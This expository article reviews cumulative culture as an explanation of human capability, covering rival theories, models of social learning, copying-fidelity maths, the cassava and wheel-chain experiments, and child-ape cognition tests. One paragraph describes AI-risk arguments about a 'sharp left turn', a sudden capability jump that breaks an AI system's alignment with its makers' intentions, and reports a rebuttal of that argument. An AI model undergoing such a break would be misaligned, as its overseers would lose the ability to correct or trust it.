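# Cumulative culture as an explanation of the rise in human capability

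## What is cumulative culture, and what is it meant to explain?

Cumulative culture is the know-how that a population improves over generations until it exceeds what any one person could invent alone. The idea came to prominence in the 1990s as an explanation of how one species of ape spread over almost all the land on Earth, then took up farming, writing and science, in too little time for its genes to change much. Some researchers instead give the main credit to individual reasoning, others to a late genetic change that made language possible, and many think that several causes strengthened one another.

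### A tropical ape in the Arctic

Chimpanzees still live only in Africa, mostly in forest. The human line split from theirs several million years ago and for a long time stayed in warm or temperate regions. Even Neanderthals lived no further north than the temperate parts of southern Eurasia, as Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) point out in *The cultural niche*. Then, within a few tens of thousands of years, foragers from the African tropics reached Australia, the Arctic Ocean and the far south of South America.

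The northern steppe of Eurasia, for example, had few useful plants and almost no trees, and the temperature could fall to −20 °C for months. People who moved there needed tailored clothing, solid shelters and some means of making heat and light. They also had to hunt animals that no African hunter had met.

Natural selection has adapted local populations to sunlight, diet and disease, but people on both sides of the dispute agree that these genetic changes account for the smaller part of human adaptation. Boyd and colleagues call the adaptations of foraging peoples mainly cultural. The psychologist Steven Pinker defends a rival explanation in *The cognitive niche* (2010), but he also judges that the Inuit owed much more to parkas, kayaks and harpoons than to changes in body shape or skin colour. All eight billion humans together are also less genetically diverse than individual populations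 of chimpanzees, according to Scientific American's *Humans conquered the planet 300 times faster than genetic evolution can explain*.

In *Cultural evolution accelerated human range expansion*, the anthropologist Charles Perreault (2026) compared the human range with those of other land mammals. He compiled range maps for nearly 6,000 species and modelled how the area a lineage occupies relates to its age, number of species and variety of body sizes (Arizona State University, *How humans took over the planet*, 2026). From those relationships he estimated that an ordinary group of mammals would need about 88 million years of biological diversification and some 2,200 species to cover the area that humans cover, whereas *Homo sapiens* did so as a single species in roughly 300,000 years.

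Perreault attributes the gap to culture. But the calculation compares humans with mammals in general, so any trait unique to humans could explain the gap, and the 88 million years are best taken as a measure of how much needs explaining. Alex Mesoudi, a cultural evolution researcher who was not involved in the work, told Scientific American that the decisive factor might turn out to be cooperation, language, individual intelligence or some mixture of them.

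The table below gives the main dates. Those for the split from the chimpanzee line and the start of the toolmaking record come from *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (Colagè and d'Errico, 2025), and the migration dates come from Boyd and colleagues. The dates for farming, writing and science are conventional round figures.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
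| 7–5 million years ago | Last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees |
| 3.3 million years ago | Start of the known record of stone tools |
| About 300,000 years ago | *Homo sapiens* appears in Africa |
| 60,000–50,000 years ago | People leave Africa for southwest Asia |
| 45,000 years ago | People reach Australia |
| 30,000 years ago | People reach the Arctic Ocean |
| About 12,000 years ago | Farming begins |
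| About 5,000 years ago | People live in nearly every land habitat outside Antarctica; writing begins |
| Last 400 years or so | Modern science develops |

*From natural theology to the extended synthesis* notes that the human population rose most steeply at the end of this period, from about 1 billion in the nineteenth century to over 8 billion today.

### Social learning, culture and cumulative culture

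Social learning is learning helped by watching another individual, being taught by one, or using what others have made. A child who learns to tie her shoelaces by following her father's fingers is learning socially, while one who finds out alone that the stove is hot is not. Social learning is common among animals, and Colagè and d'Errico list primates, fish, songbirds, whales and insects. Biologists often define teaching broadly, as anything one animal does that makes learning easier for another. By this definition, an expert can teach by putting up with a clumsy novice who gets in the way, giving the novice chances to practise, or reacting to what the novice does well and badly. Explicit instruction, where both parties know that a lesson is under way, is rare even in some human societies.

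Culture is information that a group holds and passes on by social learning rather than by genes. Many species have culture in this sense, and it can change without accumulating. *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (Mesoudi and Thornton, 2018) illustrates this with first names. Parents choose from names they have heard, and fashions change, but this year's names work no better than those of a century ago. The paper's animal example is a group of meerkats whose pups learned from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, a food that experimenters had introduced. The habit spread and then stayed the same.

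Cumulative culture is culture that improves over generations until it exceeds what one individual could invent alone. The bicycle is an example. Its spoked wheels, chain, ball bearings and inflatable tyres came from different people in different centuries, and even a clever person who had seen none of them would not invent a bicycle from raw materials in one lifetime. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared the process to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns only one way. Someone makes a primitive version of a thing, someone later improves it, others adopt the improvement, and the next improver starts from there. Many generations may copy the thing faithfully between one improvement and the next.

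Researchers have used the term in several ways, but Mesoudi and Thornton identified four core conditions: an individual or group changes a behaviour or artefact, others acquire the change by social learning, the change improves performance, and the sequence repeats so that one improvement follows another. If nobody copies an improvement, it is lost when its inventor dies. If the copied change improves nothing, the result is drift, as with first names. If the sequence happens only once, as with the meerkats' eggs, the culture is not cumulative.

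These conditions are loose enough that some animals meet them. In an experiment by Sasaki and Biro, a homing pigeon learned a route over 12 flights and then flew it 12 times with an inexperienced partner. The experimenters then replaced the more experienced bird with a new one, and repeated this for five "generations". By the end, these chains flew shorter routes than single birds or fixed pairs that had also flown repeatedly. This satisfies all four conditions, but the pigeons had little room to improve further because their routes were already close to a straight line.

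The stricter test, which Boyd and Richerson made prominent, is that the result must be something no single person could invent alone. This matters for the human case because if everyone could work out a tradition for themselves, copying it would save them trouble but would not give them abilities otherwise out of reach. Human culture is also branching and open-ended, a pattern Mesoudi and Thornton had not found in any other species. The bow and the spear-thrower, for example, are separate lines of invention that serve the same purpose. Inventors combine parts from separate lines, and the share of patents that join two or more earlier ones has grown since 1870. People also put old parts to new uses, as when shipbuilders adapted the iron hinges of cathedral and castle doors to hang rudders. Inventions can also create new problems to solve. For example, people had little reason to perfect the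 car tyre until there were cars.

### The rival explanations

Most participants in the debate accept that people learn from each other and that an average human reasons better than an average chimpanzee. They disagree about which of these facts explains the rise in human capability.

The anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed that humans occupy a "cognitive niche", an idea that Pinker, Leda Cosmides and others have developed. It starts from the observation that nearly everything an animal eats is part of another organism, which has evolved defences such as speed, armour or poison. Predators and grazers take many generations to evolve ways around those defences, but humans can think of one in an afternoon. They use intuitive ideas of physics, living things and other minds to reason about cause and effect, and so devise traps, weapons and methods of removing poison faster than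 the prey or the plant can evolve new defences. On this view, individuals improvise the solutions, and social learning spreads the effort of finding them over many people.

Pinker illustrates the point with Napoleon Chagnon's description of an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters recognised an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects at its mouth, burned old termite nest to smoke the animal out, and sealed the other exits. They dug several holes without finding it. Then one man knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the tunnel and twirled it while the others listened at the ground for the knot. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo. Pinker acknowledges that some of this reasoning came down from earlier generations. Burning termite nest sounds like inherited knowledge and using the vine sounds like improvisation, but the story doesn't rule out that the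 man had once seen somebody else do it. Much of the evidence from foraging peoples leaves it similarly unclear whether a technique was inherited or improvised.

Tomasello and some other psychologists favour the cultural-intelligence hypothesis, which holds that humans differ from other apes mainly in their skills for learning from others, and that their wider abilities grow from these skills. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich make a closely related argument about populations, under the name "cultural niche". They accept that humans are probably better than chimpanzees at planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds, but they argue that nobody is clever enough to work out everything needed to survive in even one habitat. People manage, they argue, because they inherit techniques that earlier generations improved piece by piece.

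One disagreement between the two camps can be tested. If useful techniques come from individual insight, somebody should have understood why they work, and that understanding should be passed on with them. Boyd and colleagues expect instead that people will often use good techniques without knowing why they work. Other doubters include proponents of "cultural attraction", who think much of human culture consists of intuitively appealing traditions that a person could reconstruct alone, and some evolutionary psychologists, who think culture plays hardly any part in producing differences in behaviour.

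Other researchers attribute the rise in human capability to a late genetic change. The linguist Noam Chomsky and his collaborators think the essential novelty was Merge, an operation that joins two linguistic units into one. It can join "red" and "boat", then join the result to another word, and so on without limit. *How Could Language Have Evolved?* (Bolhuis, Tattersall, Chomsky and colleagues, 2014) argues that Merge explains why language is both recent and stable. *All or nothing* (Berwick and Chomsky, 2019) maintains that Merge evolved in a single step, but accepts that language as a whole took many. The strongest version of the theory is that a single mutation produced Merge. *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* disputes that version.

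The anthropologist Richard Klein (1995) came to a similar idea from archaeology. He proposed that the brain's organisation advanced in Africa between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago, but conceded that fossil skulls can hardly confirm this, because they record size much better than structure. In Stanford Magazine's *Suddenly Smarter* he suggests that the change may have produced modern spoken language. Language can also be part of the explanation without a late mutation. *What is human language, when did it evolve* describes language as a high-fidelity code for passing detailed information down the generations, which would make it part of how cumulative culture works.

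The remaining possibility is gene-culture coevolution, in which cultural practices change genes and those genetic changes make further changes in culture possible. Few people in the dispute reject it outright. Pinker thinks that know-how, language and cooperation each made the other two more valuable, and Boyd and colleagues say that reliance on culture altered the later course of human evolution. The disagreement is about which changes caused which. According to *The origins of human cumulative culture*, for instance, advanced human cognition is largely a result of selection for passing culture on efficiently, although psychologists have often treated it as the cause of cumulative culture.

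A feedback loop need not involve genes. Hallett, Cerasoni and colleagues (2025), in *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal*, conclude that people had already widened their range of habitats before the major dispersal out of Africa about 50,000 years ago. Andrea Manica, a member of the team, speculated to The New York Times (2025) that groups pushing into harsh environments met each other more often, and that the ideas they exchanged allowed them to push further.

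The explanations lead to different expectations about people cut off from others. If human capability comes mainly from individual reasoning, a capable adult stranded in unfamiliar country should be able to work out how to survive there. If it comes mainly from knowledge inherited from others, the same adult should be in serious trouble, and a small isolated group should be liable to lose skills it once had. A late genetic change should have left traces in the dates of the archaeological record and in the genome.

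### The inner-loop account

An argument about artificial intelligence draws on the same history. It divides human evolution into an outer loop, natural selection acting on genes across generations, and an inner loop, learning within each lifetime. According to this inner-loop account, human capability outran natural selection because selection had built the brain, which gained abilities far more quickly than selection could add them. Some writers on AI risk, including Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, think that the training of AI systems could go the same way. They warn of a "sharp left turn", a sudden, general jump in a system's capability that breaks its alignment with what its makers intend. The AI researcher Quintin Pope describes the inner-loop account in order to reject it in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023).

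In his objection, Pope distinguishes between better learners and learners who inherit knowledge from earlier generations. Other animals also learn throughout their lives, but he argues that without culture, what each generation learns is lost when it dies. He thinks the brains of human ancestors improved gradually, with little effect until culture let each generation pass on part of what it had learned. If he is wrong and better learners made the difference, a modest change in a learner's design may be enough to start a surge in capability. If he is right, the human surge came from removing a bottleneck, and anyone who predicts another surge by analogy has to find a comparable bottleneck in the new case.

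## How can a group know more than any member could work out alone?

A population can arrive at a technique that no member could have designed only if people vary what they do, copy some versions more often than others, combine parts from different sources, and keep the results long enough for someone to improve them further.

The keel of the West Greenland kayak developed in this way, according to Boyd and colleagues. When guns first reached West Greenland, hunters could not shoot from a kayak, because it veered off course before they could pick up the gun and aim. In 1824 a prominent hunter, Jens Reimer, began trying to fix this. He first trailed a line behind the boat, which failed, and then fastened a partly submerged wooden plate to the stern, imitating the rudders on European ships. The plate was noisy and its fastenings tended to break. Younger hunters copied it anyway, perhaps because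 Reimer was successful and admired. Embarrassed by their crude versions, they hid them below the waterline, where the plates worked and let the hunters shoot from their kayaks. Over the next 50 years, small improvements led to the modern keel.

### How improvements build up

New versions of a technique come from deliberate experiments like Reimer's, from unintended changes like those of the younger hunters, and from accidents, such as Charles Goodyear spilling rubber on a hot stove. Small changes are more likely to help than large ones. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich explain why in *The cultural evolution of technology*, using an argument that the statistician Ronald Fisher made about genes. Imagine every possible bow as a point on a landscape, where higher ground means a better bow. Close to any point, the ground is almost an even slope, so a tiny step in a random direction goes uphill about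 half the time. A big random step helps only if it heads towards the distant peak. Tinkering with a fairly good bow is therefore much easier than designing one from nothing. Tinkering can still be slow. North American blacksmiths took about a century to turn the European trade axe into one with a heavier, flat-backed head, which swings more accurately and doubles as a hammer.

Some animals copy well but rarely invent. *Beyond social learning* (Singh, Acerbi and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which a string-pulling technique spread from one bumblebee to most of the foragers in its colony, although almost no bee could discover it alone.

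People often copy whoever succeeds. A young hunter, for example, might notice that his uncle's bow shoots farther than his own. The uncle's bow is thicker, tapers less and has a different plait in the sinew. The young man copies all three features, although only the plait makes a difference. If many people do the same, the useful plait becomes more common even if nobody knows that it matters, because it reliably goes with good shooting. The other two features don't, so copying doesn't consistently favor them.

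Another rule is to copy prestigious people, which helps when a learner cannot easily judge skill. In Fiji, for example, pregnant and breastfeeding women avoid certain fish that can contain toxins. Boyd and colleagues report that women seem to learn these taboos selectively from prestigious women. But prestige is a loose guide to skill, since people also copy those they admire in matters where the admired person has no special skill. Such copying can even set off a runaway process in which followers take up harmful practices, such as risking their lives to climb icy peaks.

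Learners can also copy the majority. If people in a group have been learning and choosing whom to copy sensibly, the most common practice is likely to be a decent one. Copying it can also keep a tradition stable when individual copies are inaccurate, because a learner who watches ten people can disregard the one who does it wrong. But every improvement begins as a minority practice, so strict conformists would never adopt one.

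Recombination lets people make something new without inventing any of its parts. An Inuit hunter might copy the shape of his bow from the best bowyer in his own community and the plaiting from the best hunter in a neighboring one. His bow could then be better than any from the previous generation.

None of this helps if details are lost in copying. In one experiment, the psychologist Tom Griffiths and his collaborators showed a participant 50 pairs of numbers that followed a straight line, a curve or no pattern. The participant had to guess the second number of each pair from the first, and those guesses became the training examples for the next person. By the fifth person, the guesses in all four chains of participants had settled on a straight line, whatever the original pattern. Proponents of cultural attraction expect a similar drift in real traditions. Boyd and colleagues reply that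 no inborn preference could lead people to the short, recurved, sinew-backed bow of the Plains Indians, which has many details suited to hunting bison on horseback. People must have copied those details accurately enough to preserve them.

### Rogers' paradox

Copying alone does not make a population better adapted, even though it saves effort. The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed this in 1988 with a simple model in which the environment occasionally switches between two states, each with its own best behaviour. Learners spend effort finding out which behaviour is currently best. Imitators avoid that effort by copying a random person, but they risk acquiring an outdated behaviour.

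Suppose the right behaviour is worth 10 points and learning it takes away 3, so a learner ends up with 7. The first imitator in a population of learners almost always copies someone who is right and averages nearly 10, so natural selection favours imitation. As imitators become common, they increasingly copy other imitators, and the learner who was originally copied may have learned before the environment changed. Imitation stops spreading when only 70% of imitators have the right behaviour, because they then average 7 points, the same as learners. The whole population then averages 7, as it did before anyone imitated.

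Boyd and colleagues use Rogers' result against the cognitive-niche argument that social learning is useful because it spreads the effort of making a discovery over many people. If saving effort is the only benefit, imitators multiply until the benefit is gone. But Clark Barrett, Cosmides and Tooby, who make that argument, also wrote of a "ratchet-like accumulation of knowledge", and accumulation is one way to resolve the paradox. Rogers' model therefore undermines the argument about shared effort more than it undermines the cognitive niche as a whole.

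People can also escape the paradox by choosing when to copy. Suppose learning takes 1 point from the half of the population who happen to come across clear evidence, and 5 points from everyone else. If everybody learns alone, the average is still 7. If the lucky half learns and the other half copies, the learners get 9, and the population's average rises above 7 as long as more than half of the copiers get the right behaviour. In the more general models of Boyd and colleagues, natural selection can produce a population where most people copy most of the time, and this population still does better than one without copying.

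A learner in Rogers' model finds the best behaviour in one go, which leaves nothing to improve, but a real bow can always be made a little better. Someone who copies a good bow and then spends a year improving it will end up with a better one than someone who spends that year starting from scratch, and the next generation can begin from the improved bow. When improvements accumulate like this, copying makes each person's own effort more productive. Models in which people interact mainly with relatives also avoid Rogers' result, because some of the benefit of a discovery that took effort then goes to the discoverer's kin.

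### How accurate does copying need to be?

Transmission fidelity is the probability that a skill is copied well enough to be passed on again. Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, argue that a small increase in fidelity can have a large effect on culture, because people can only improve a skill that still exists.

Suppose the inventor of a skill passes it to one successor with probability *p*, and each successor does the same. The skill is certain to exist in the inventor's generation, and it survives to the next with probability *p*, to the one after that with probability *p*², and so on. On average, it lasts 1 + *p* + *p*² + … = 1/(1 − *p*) generations.

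| Chance that each copy succeeds | Average life of the skill in generations | In years, at 25 years a generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 50 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 250 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 500 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2,500 |

Improving accuracy from 0.50 to 0.60 makes a skill last only half a generation longer, while improving it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 90 generations. A skill that lasts 100 generations instead of ten also gives people ten times as long to improve it or combine it with something else.

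The formula assumes one teacher and one learner, so it often understates a skill's chance of survival. If a learner has two independent chances to pick up the skill, each 90% likely to succeed, the risk of missing it is only 1%, and the skill lasts 100 generations on average instead of ten. If each expert has three learners and half of them succeed, the number of experts tends to grow, and the skill may never die out. Singh and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that people need several exposures for a tradition to remain stable, and theoretical work in which learning from a single parent is often not enough to maintain culture. Population size matters too. The formula also treats each copy as a complete success or failure, although a learner may get most of a skill right, improve it, or rediscover something that others had lost.

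Lewis and Laland's own evidence comes from a computer simulation of the traits a group holds. At each of 5,000 steps, the group invents one of ten basic traits, combines two traits, modifies one or loses one. Less useful traits are more likely to be lost. Lewis and Laland used a lower loss rate to represent more accurate copying, which makes traits last longer. Culture accumulated only when losses made up no more than half of all events, and it became much richer when that share fell from 50% to 40%. In separate analyses, the loss rate explained 75% of the variation in an overall measure of cumulative culture, and the combination rate explained 30%. The rate at which the group invented basic traits had no significant effect.

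The threshold of one half depends heavily on how the simulation was designed. Every event was either a gain or a loss, so a group with more losses than gains was bound to end up with little. Lewis and Laland also ran a version in which the rates varied independently. Loss still mattered most, but modification now had a larger effect than combination. The weak effect of new invention is less informative, because the model did not allow anybody to invent a complex, highly useful trait from scratch. Groups with very low loss and a lot of modification also accumulated many poor variants, because they rarely lost any.

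People have several ways to copy one another more faithfully. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists language, joint attention, teaching and simplified steps among them, and adds that explicit teaching is more common where culture is more complex. A demonstrator can also show that an action is meant for the learner, who then knows which parts to attend to. According to *If we are all cultural Darwinians what’s the fuss about*, preschool children copy an action more faithfully when they are just told that it is the conventional way to do something.

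Cumulative culture may be harder to start than to sustain. In the simulations of *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, when social learning was already widespread, it evolved along with large brains under a wide range of conditions once copying fidelity exceeded 85%. When the animals began by learning mostly alone, the threshold was close to 100%, although the modellers acknowledge that their assumptions disfavoured social learning and may exaggerate the effect. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) similarly suggests that accurate copying may need stricter or rarer conditions than rough copying, which could explain why social learning is common among animals but cumulative culture is rare.

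Nobody knows how close real traditions come to any of these thresholds. Lewis and Laland found no measurements of typical fidelity in any species, and Boyd and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of human cultural learning outside the laboratory is unknown. Some experimental evidence suggests that lower accuracy can be enough. In *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, chains of people made baskets after being taught, after imitating the previous maker, or by emulation, which means working from the finished product. The emulation chains copied rather inaccurately, but their baskets' performance improved as much as the others' did. People chose different materials when the previous basket had performed poorly. Teaching produced more robust baskets, however. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of such experiments, concludes that accurate transmission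 makes accumulation more likely, but that selectively copying successful solutions can be enough.

### How much do people need to understand?

Cassava, or manioc, is a starchy root and a staple food in much of the tropics. Its bitter varieties contain compounds that release cyanide when the root is crushed or eaten. Amazonian cooks traditionally peel and grate the root, wash and squeeze the pulp, let it stand, and then cook it. Someone who left out a step might notice nothing wrong, because small amounts of cyanide can take months or years to cause harm. A cook who relied on her own experience could therefore conclude that the extra work was unnecessary, while one who copied her mother would be safe.

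Henrich uses the example of manioc to argue that a procedure can pass effectively from one generation to the next even though the people who use it do not know the reasons for its steps. Fijian women likewise share fish taboos but give quite different explanations for them, and they pass on little information besides the taboos.

These cases are good evidence that useful techniques can survive without an explanation, but weaker evidence about how the techniques began. Somebody may once have reasoned that the bitter taste came from a poison and looked for ways to wash it out. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* points out that reasons also become valuable when circumstances change. A family whose stream has dried up would need to know whether washing the pulp is essential or merely customary.

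In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues published an experiment on whether people can improve a device over several generations without understanding it better. The device was a wheel that rolled down a one-metre sloping track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide to any of 12 positions. Weights close to the axle make the wheel easier to spin, and a wheel whose weight is off-centre can accelerate better at the start.

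The experimenters recruited 140 people through universities in Lille and arranged them in chains of five. Each person had five attempts to make the wheel faster, and everyone after the first in a chain could see the previous person's last two settings and the resulting speeds. Participants earned money for their own results and their successor's. Afterwards, they predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

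In the 14 chains that passed on only settings, the average speed on a person's last attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth. The fastest possible wheel travelled at about 154, so the chains had made more than 70% of the possible improvement over the first generation. Scores on the test of understanding barely changed, going from 4.60 to 4.47 out of 10.

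Participants in another 14 chains could also pass on a written theory. Their wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 people who received a theory, six got one that covered both relevant factors, 32 got one about a single factor, and 18 got one about neither. A theory about one factor led people to try a narrower range of wheels. They understood that factor better than people who had received no theory, but understood the other factor worse.

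The experiment supports the claim that a technology can improve while its users' understanding stays the same, but it does not show that the technology could have improved if they had understood nothing. Even in the first generation, participants' intuitions tended to lead them to try sensible positions for the wheel's centre of mass, which made the search faster.

François Osiurak and colleagues partly repeated the experiment in Lyon and reached a different conclusion. They emphasise technical reasoning, an implicit, non-verbal ability to reason about the properties of physical objects and apply what one has learned to new situations. According to *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024), the Lyon team found that people who worked with the wheel came to understand it better even without information from others,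 and that reproducing a predecessor's wheel could also improve technical reasoning. Osiurak and colleagues accept that social learning contributes to technical expertise but deny that it is the only source.

Högberg and colleagues then ran a third version with 90 people in Gothenburg. The wheels again became faster. Scores on the ten-pair test rose slightly but were unrelated to wheel speed. The written theories improved over the first four generations, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test was flawed, because participants practised building wheels but were then tested on comparing them.

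This criticism weakens the Lille team's claim that understanding did not improve. But the Gothenburg participants also inherited theories from their predecessors, so the better theories may be a product of cumulative culture. The correlation also does not show whether good theories led to fast wheels or fast wheels made it easier to write good theories. Högberg and colleagues also doubt that students who set weights through a computer interface can tell us much about hunters who handled bows and raw materials from childhood.

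### Improvised reasoning and inherited technique

Tooby and Cosmides distinguish "dedicated intelligence", specialised mechanisms for problems that a species has faced repeatedly, from "improvisational intelligence", which can deal with new problems within a lifetime. They believe that only humans have the second kind, which rests on causal reasoning. Part of this view's appeal is that blind variation wastes effort. Someone with even a rough idea of why a trap works will try fewer useless changes, as Pinker's armadillo hunters seem to have done.

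Boyd, Richerson and Henrich respond that a rough idea is not enough for the technologies foragers depend on. The Inuit, for example, had no long pieces of springy wood, so they made short bows, which bend more sharply and break more easily. They therefore made the limbs thin and wide, curved them forward at the tips, and strengthened the back with sinew. They lashed the sinew on, probably because animal glue would not hold in the damp cold. These features interact, and engineers learned the physical principles behind such artefacts only in the last two or three centuries. In their view, one clever bowyer might find one of these improvements, but hardly all of them.

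The argument is persuasive about the complete bow, but it leaves open how people came up with each part. Boyd and colleagues allow for an intermediate possibility, in which people have a limited understanding of causes that helps them make useful changes more often than they would by chance, while others adopt those changes mainly because they see successful people using them. Reasoning would then affect how quickly a technology improves, and inheritance would determine how far it can go beyond what one person could design.

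The philosopher Kim Sterelny also takes a middle position. He compares human learning to an apprenticeship. Adults give the young access to tools, materials, unfinished work and advice, and the young learn largely by trying things for themselves. An apprentice inherits a technique and comes to understand part of it through practice. The wheel experiments leave out most of this, because participants had only five attempts and never met the previous participant.

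How much an apprentice can work out alone depends on the object. The basket makers could reconstruct a design from a finished basket by reasoning about how it held together, and *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* suggests that the earliest human tools were simple enough for people to do the same. Reconstruction becomes less plausible as it gets harder to tell from an object's form how it was made. A population that starts with tools anyone could reconstruct may therefore end up with tools that newcomers can learn to make only from the people who already make them.

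## Are humans smarter than apes, or better at learning from each other?

Two-and-a-half-year-old children do about as well as chimpanzees on problems about objects, but far better on problems that involve other people. Supporters of the cultural-intelligence hypothesis see this as evidence that social learning is the main human speciality. Critics reply that the tests favoured the children. Recent experiments also suggest that other animals can learn more from each other than many researchers assumed.

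### Sixteen tasks for children and apes

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) compared two hypotheses in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. If humans just have more general intelligence, with better memory, faster learning and sounder inferences, children should outdo apes by a similar margin on every kind of task. If the cultural-intelligence hypothesis is right, children at some age before they start school should match apes on physical tasks but already outdo them on social ones.

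The team tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children from a German city. The chimpanzees lived in African sanctuaries and averaged ten years old, while the orangutans lived in an Indonesian care centre and averaged six. The children had been talking for about a year. Every participant did all 16 tasks, which took three to five hours over several days.

Ten of the tasks dealt with space, quantities and causes. For example, participants had to track a hidden reward after it moved, judge which of two amounts was larger, or work out from a noise where a reward was. The other six dealt with social learning, communication and theory of mind (the ability to understand what others see, want or intend). In the social-learning task, an experimenter showed participants how to solve a simple problem whose solution was not obvious.

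| Average score (% correct) | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |

These averages depend heavily on a few tasks. Social learning, tested in only three trials, accounts for about two thirds of the children's lead over chimpanzees on social tasks. Without it, the lead shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20. On another social task, gesturing to get a hidden reward, all three species did about equally well.

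The tie on causality also depends on one task. In three of the four causal tasks, participants had to make a judgement before they acted, and the children averaged 80% and the chimpanzees 63%. The fourth was a single attempt to pull in a reward with a stick, and 74% of the chimpanzees succeeded, compared with 23% of the children. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans might therefore specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's thoughts as a special case. That would suit defenders of the cognitive niche, who put causal reasoning at the centre of human success. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that even then, this understanding may have evolved first for dealing with other people and spread to physical problems later.

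Guessing makes scores on the battery's physical and social tasks harder to compare. Participants could succeed by luck on 90% of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones, and lucky guesses tend to narrow the gap between weak and strong participants' scores.

Other species have also done surprisingly well. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tasks to 18 macaques and baboons, and their results were largely similar to the apes'. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* makes a similar claim for ravens. Either these animals reason about as well as apes, or the tasks are too coarse to show the difference. In the second case, equal scores for children and chimpanzees are weak evidence that they reason equally well.

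### Were the tests fair to the apes?

Soon after the results came out, de Waal, Boesch and Horner (2008), in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, objected that a human tester puts apes at a disadvantage, particularly on social tasks. They also pointed out that the children received spoken instructions and sat on or next to a parent, who might have given unintended cues, while the apes were alone and confined. In other experiments, apes had learned from a familiar ape or from a human they had bonded with.

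In a published reply, Herrmann and colleagues argued that only the tester's species could explain why apes did worse specifically on social tasks, because the other differences applied to the physical tasks too. The only experiment that had directly compared human and ape demonstrators found no difference between them. The children were also shyer than the apes with unfamiliar people and objects.

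This reply assumes that parents and spoken instructions affected both kinds of task equally, which is far from certain. Herrmann and colleagues also claimed only that children more often follow the exact method they have seen, whereas apes often prefer to solve the problem in their own way, not that apes cannot learn socially. The gap of 76 percentage points may therefore partly reflect how inclined each species is to copy, as well as how able it is to do so.

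Children also come to the tests with more relevant experience. By the age of two and a half, they have spent every day among people who point at things, look at things and hand them over. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) argue in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* that this gives children practice for the social tasks, and that most captive apes never get such practice. Leavens re-examined an earlier pointing experiment in which children had outperformed a group of apes. Two of those apes, an orangutan called Chantek and a chimpanzee called Erika, had grown up in human surroundings and did about as well as the children. Two apes are a very small sample, but their scores suggest that upbringing explains part of the gap.

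Small differences in procedure can matter too. Another experiment tested one-year-olds with toys that were out of reach but less than two metres away, and apes with food six metres away. About half of the infants pointed to a toy from where they were, while none of the ten apes gestured towards the food without first moving as close to it as possible. When Leavens and other researchers placed food at roughly the distance used for the infants, about half of 166 chimpanzees signalled from where they were.

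Tomasello and Call (2008), in *Assessing the validity of ape-human comparisons*, responded to similar criticisms from the primatologist Christophe Boesch. They argued that no evidence showed captive apes to have fewer cognitive skills than wild ones, and that some evidence showed apes raised by humans to have more. They also knew of no evidence that Western middle-class children differ from other children in basic abilities at a very early age. However, the evidence about human-raised apes also supports the critics, because it implies that an ape's score depends on its upbringing.

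Herrmann and colleagues note that domestic dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, perhaps because people have bred them to live in human company. This could mean that social skills evolve separately from general intelligence, or that the social tasks reward familiarity with humans.

Later experiments tested some of the objections. Kalan and Tennie (2026), in *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, report that apes still failed to copy particular actions when trained apes demonstrated them, and that children still copied when they were behind bars. Ammie Kalan studies wild apes and Claudio Tennie captive ones, and they wrote the paper together to reduce hostility between the two fields. But Tennie ran several of the experiments himself, and both agree that what apes copy is still an open question. Apes can also learn to imitate through training, and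 in one project brain scans showed structural changes that matched their improvement. Children probably copy more readily than apes, but nobody knows how much smaller the gap would be if both had the same upbringing.

### Building on a solution

Cumulative culture requires a group to improve a solution as well as copy it. In 2012 Dean and colleagues tested this by giving a puzzle box to groups of preschool children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys. *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* explains that the box had several levels, and that longer sequences of actions produced better rewards. According to *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, the more advanced solutions spread within the groups of children but not within those of chimpanzees or monkeys.

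The children often taught each other, imitated each other and shared, and the researchers did not see this in the other species. Dean and colleagues proposed that these behaviours, combined with spoken instruction, allow humans to pass on skills accurately enough for culture to accumulate. The experiment cannot show which of these mattered most, because the same children did all of them.

Tomasello and Moll (2010), in *The Gap is Social*, attribute such behaviour to "shared intentionality", the ability and motivation to pursue a goal with someone else. They describe an experiment in which an adult began a joint task or game with a chimpanzee or a child aged 18 or 24 months, then suddenly stopped. Every child tried at least once to get the adult to continue, but none of the chimpanzees did. However, the experiment included only three chimpanzees, and Leavens and colleagues argue that later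 research has refuted the conclusion by finding the relevant behaviour in apes.

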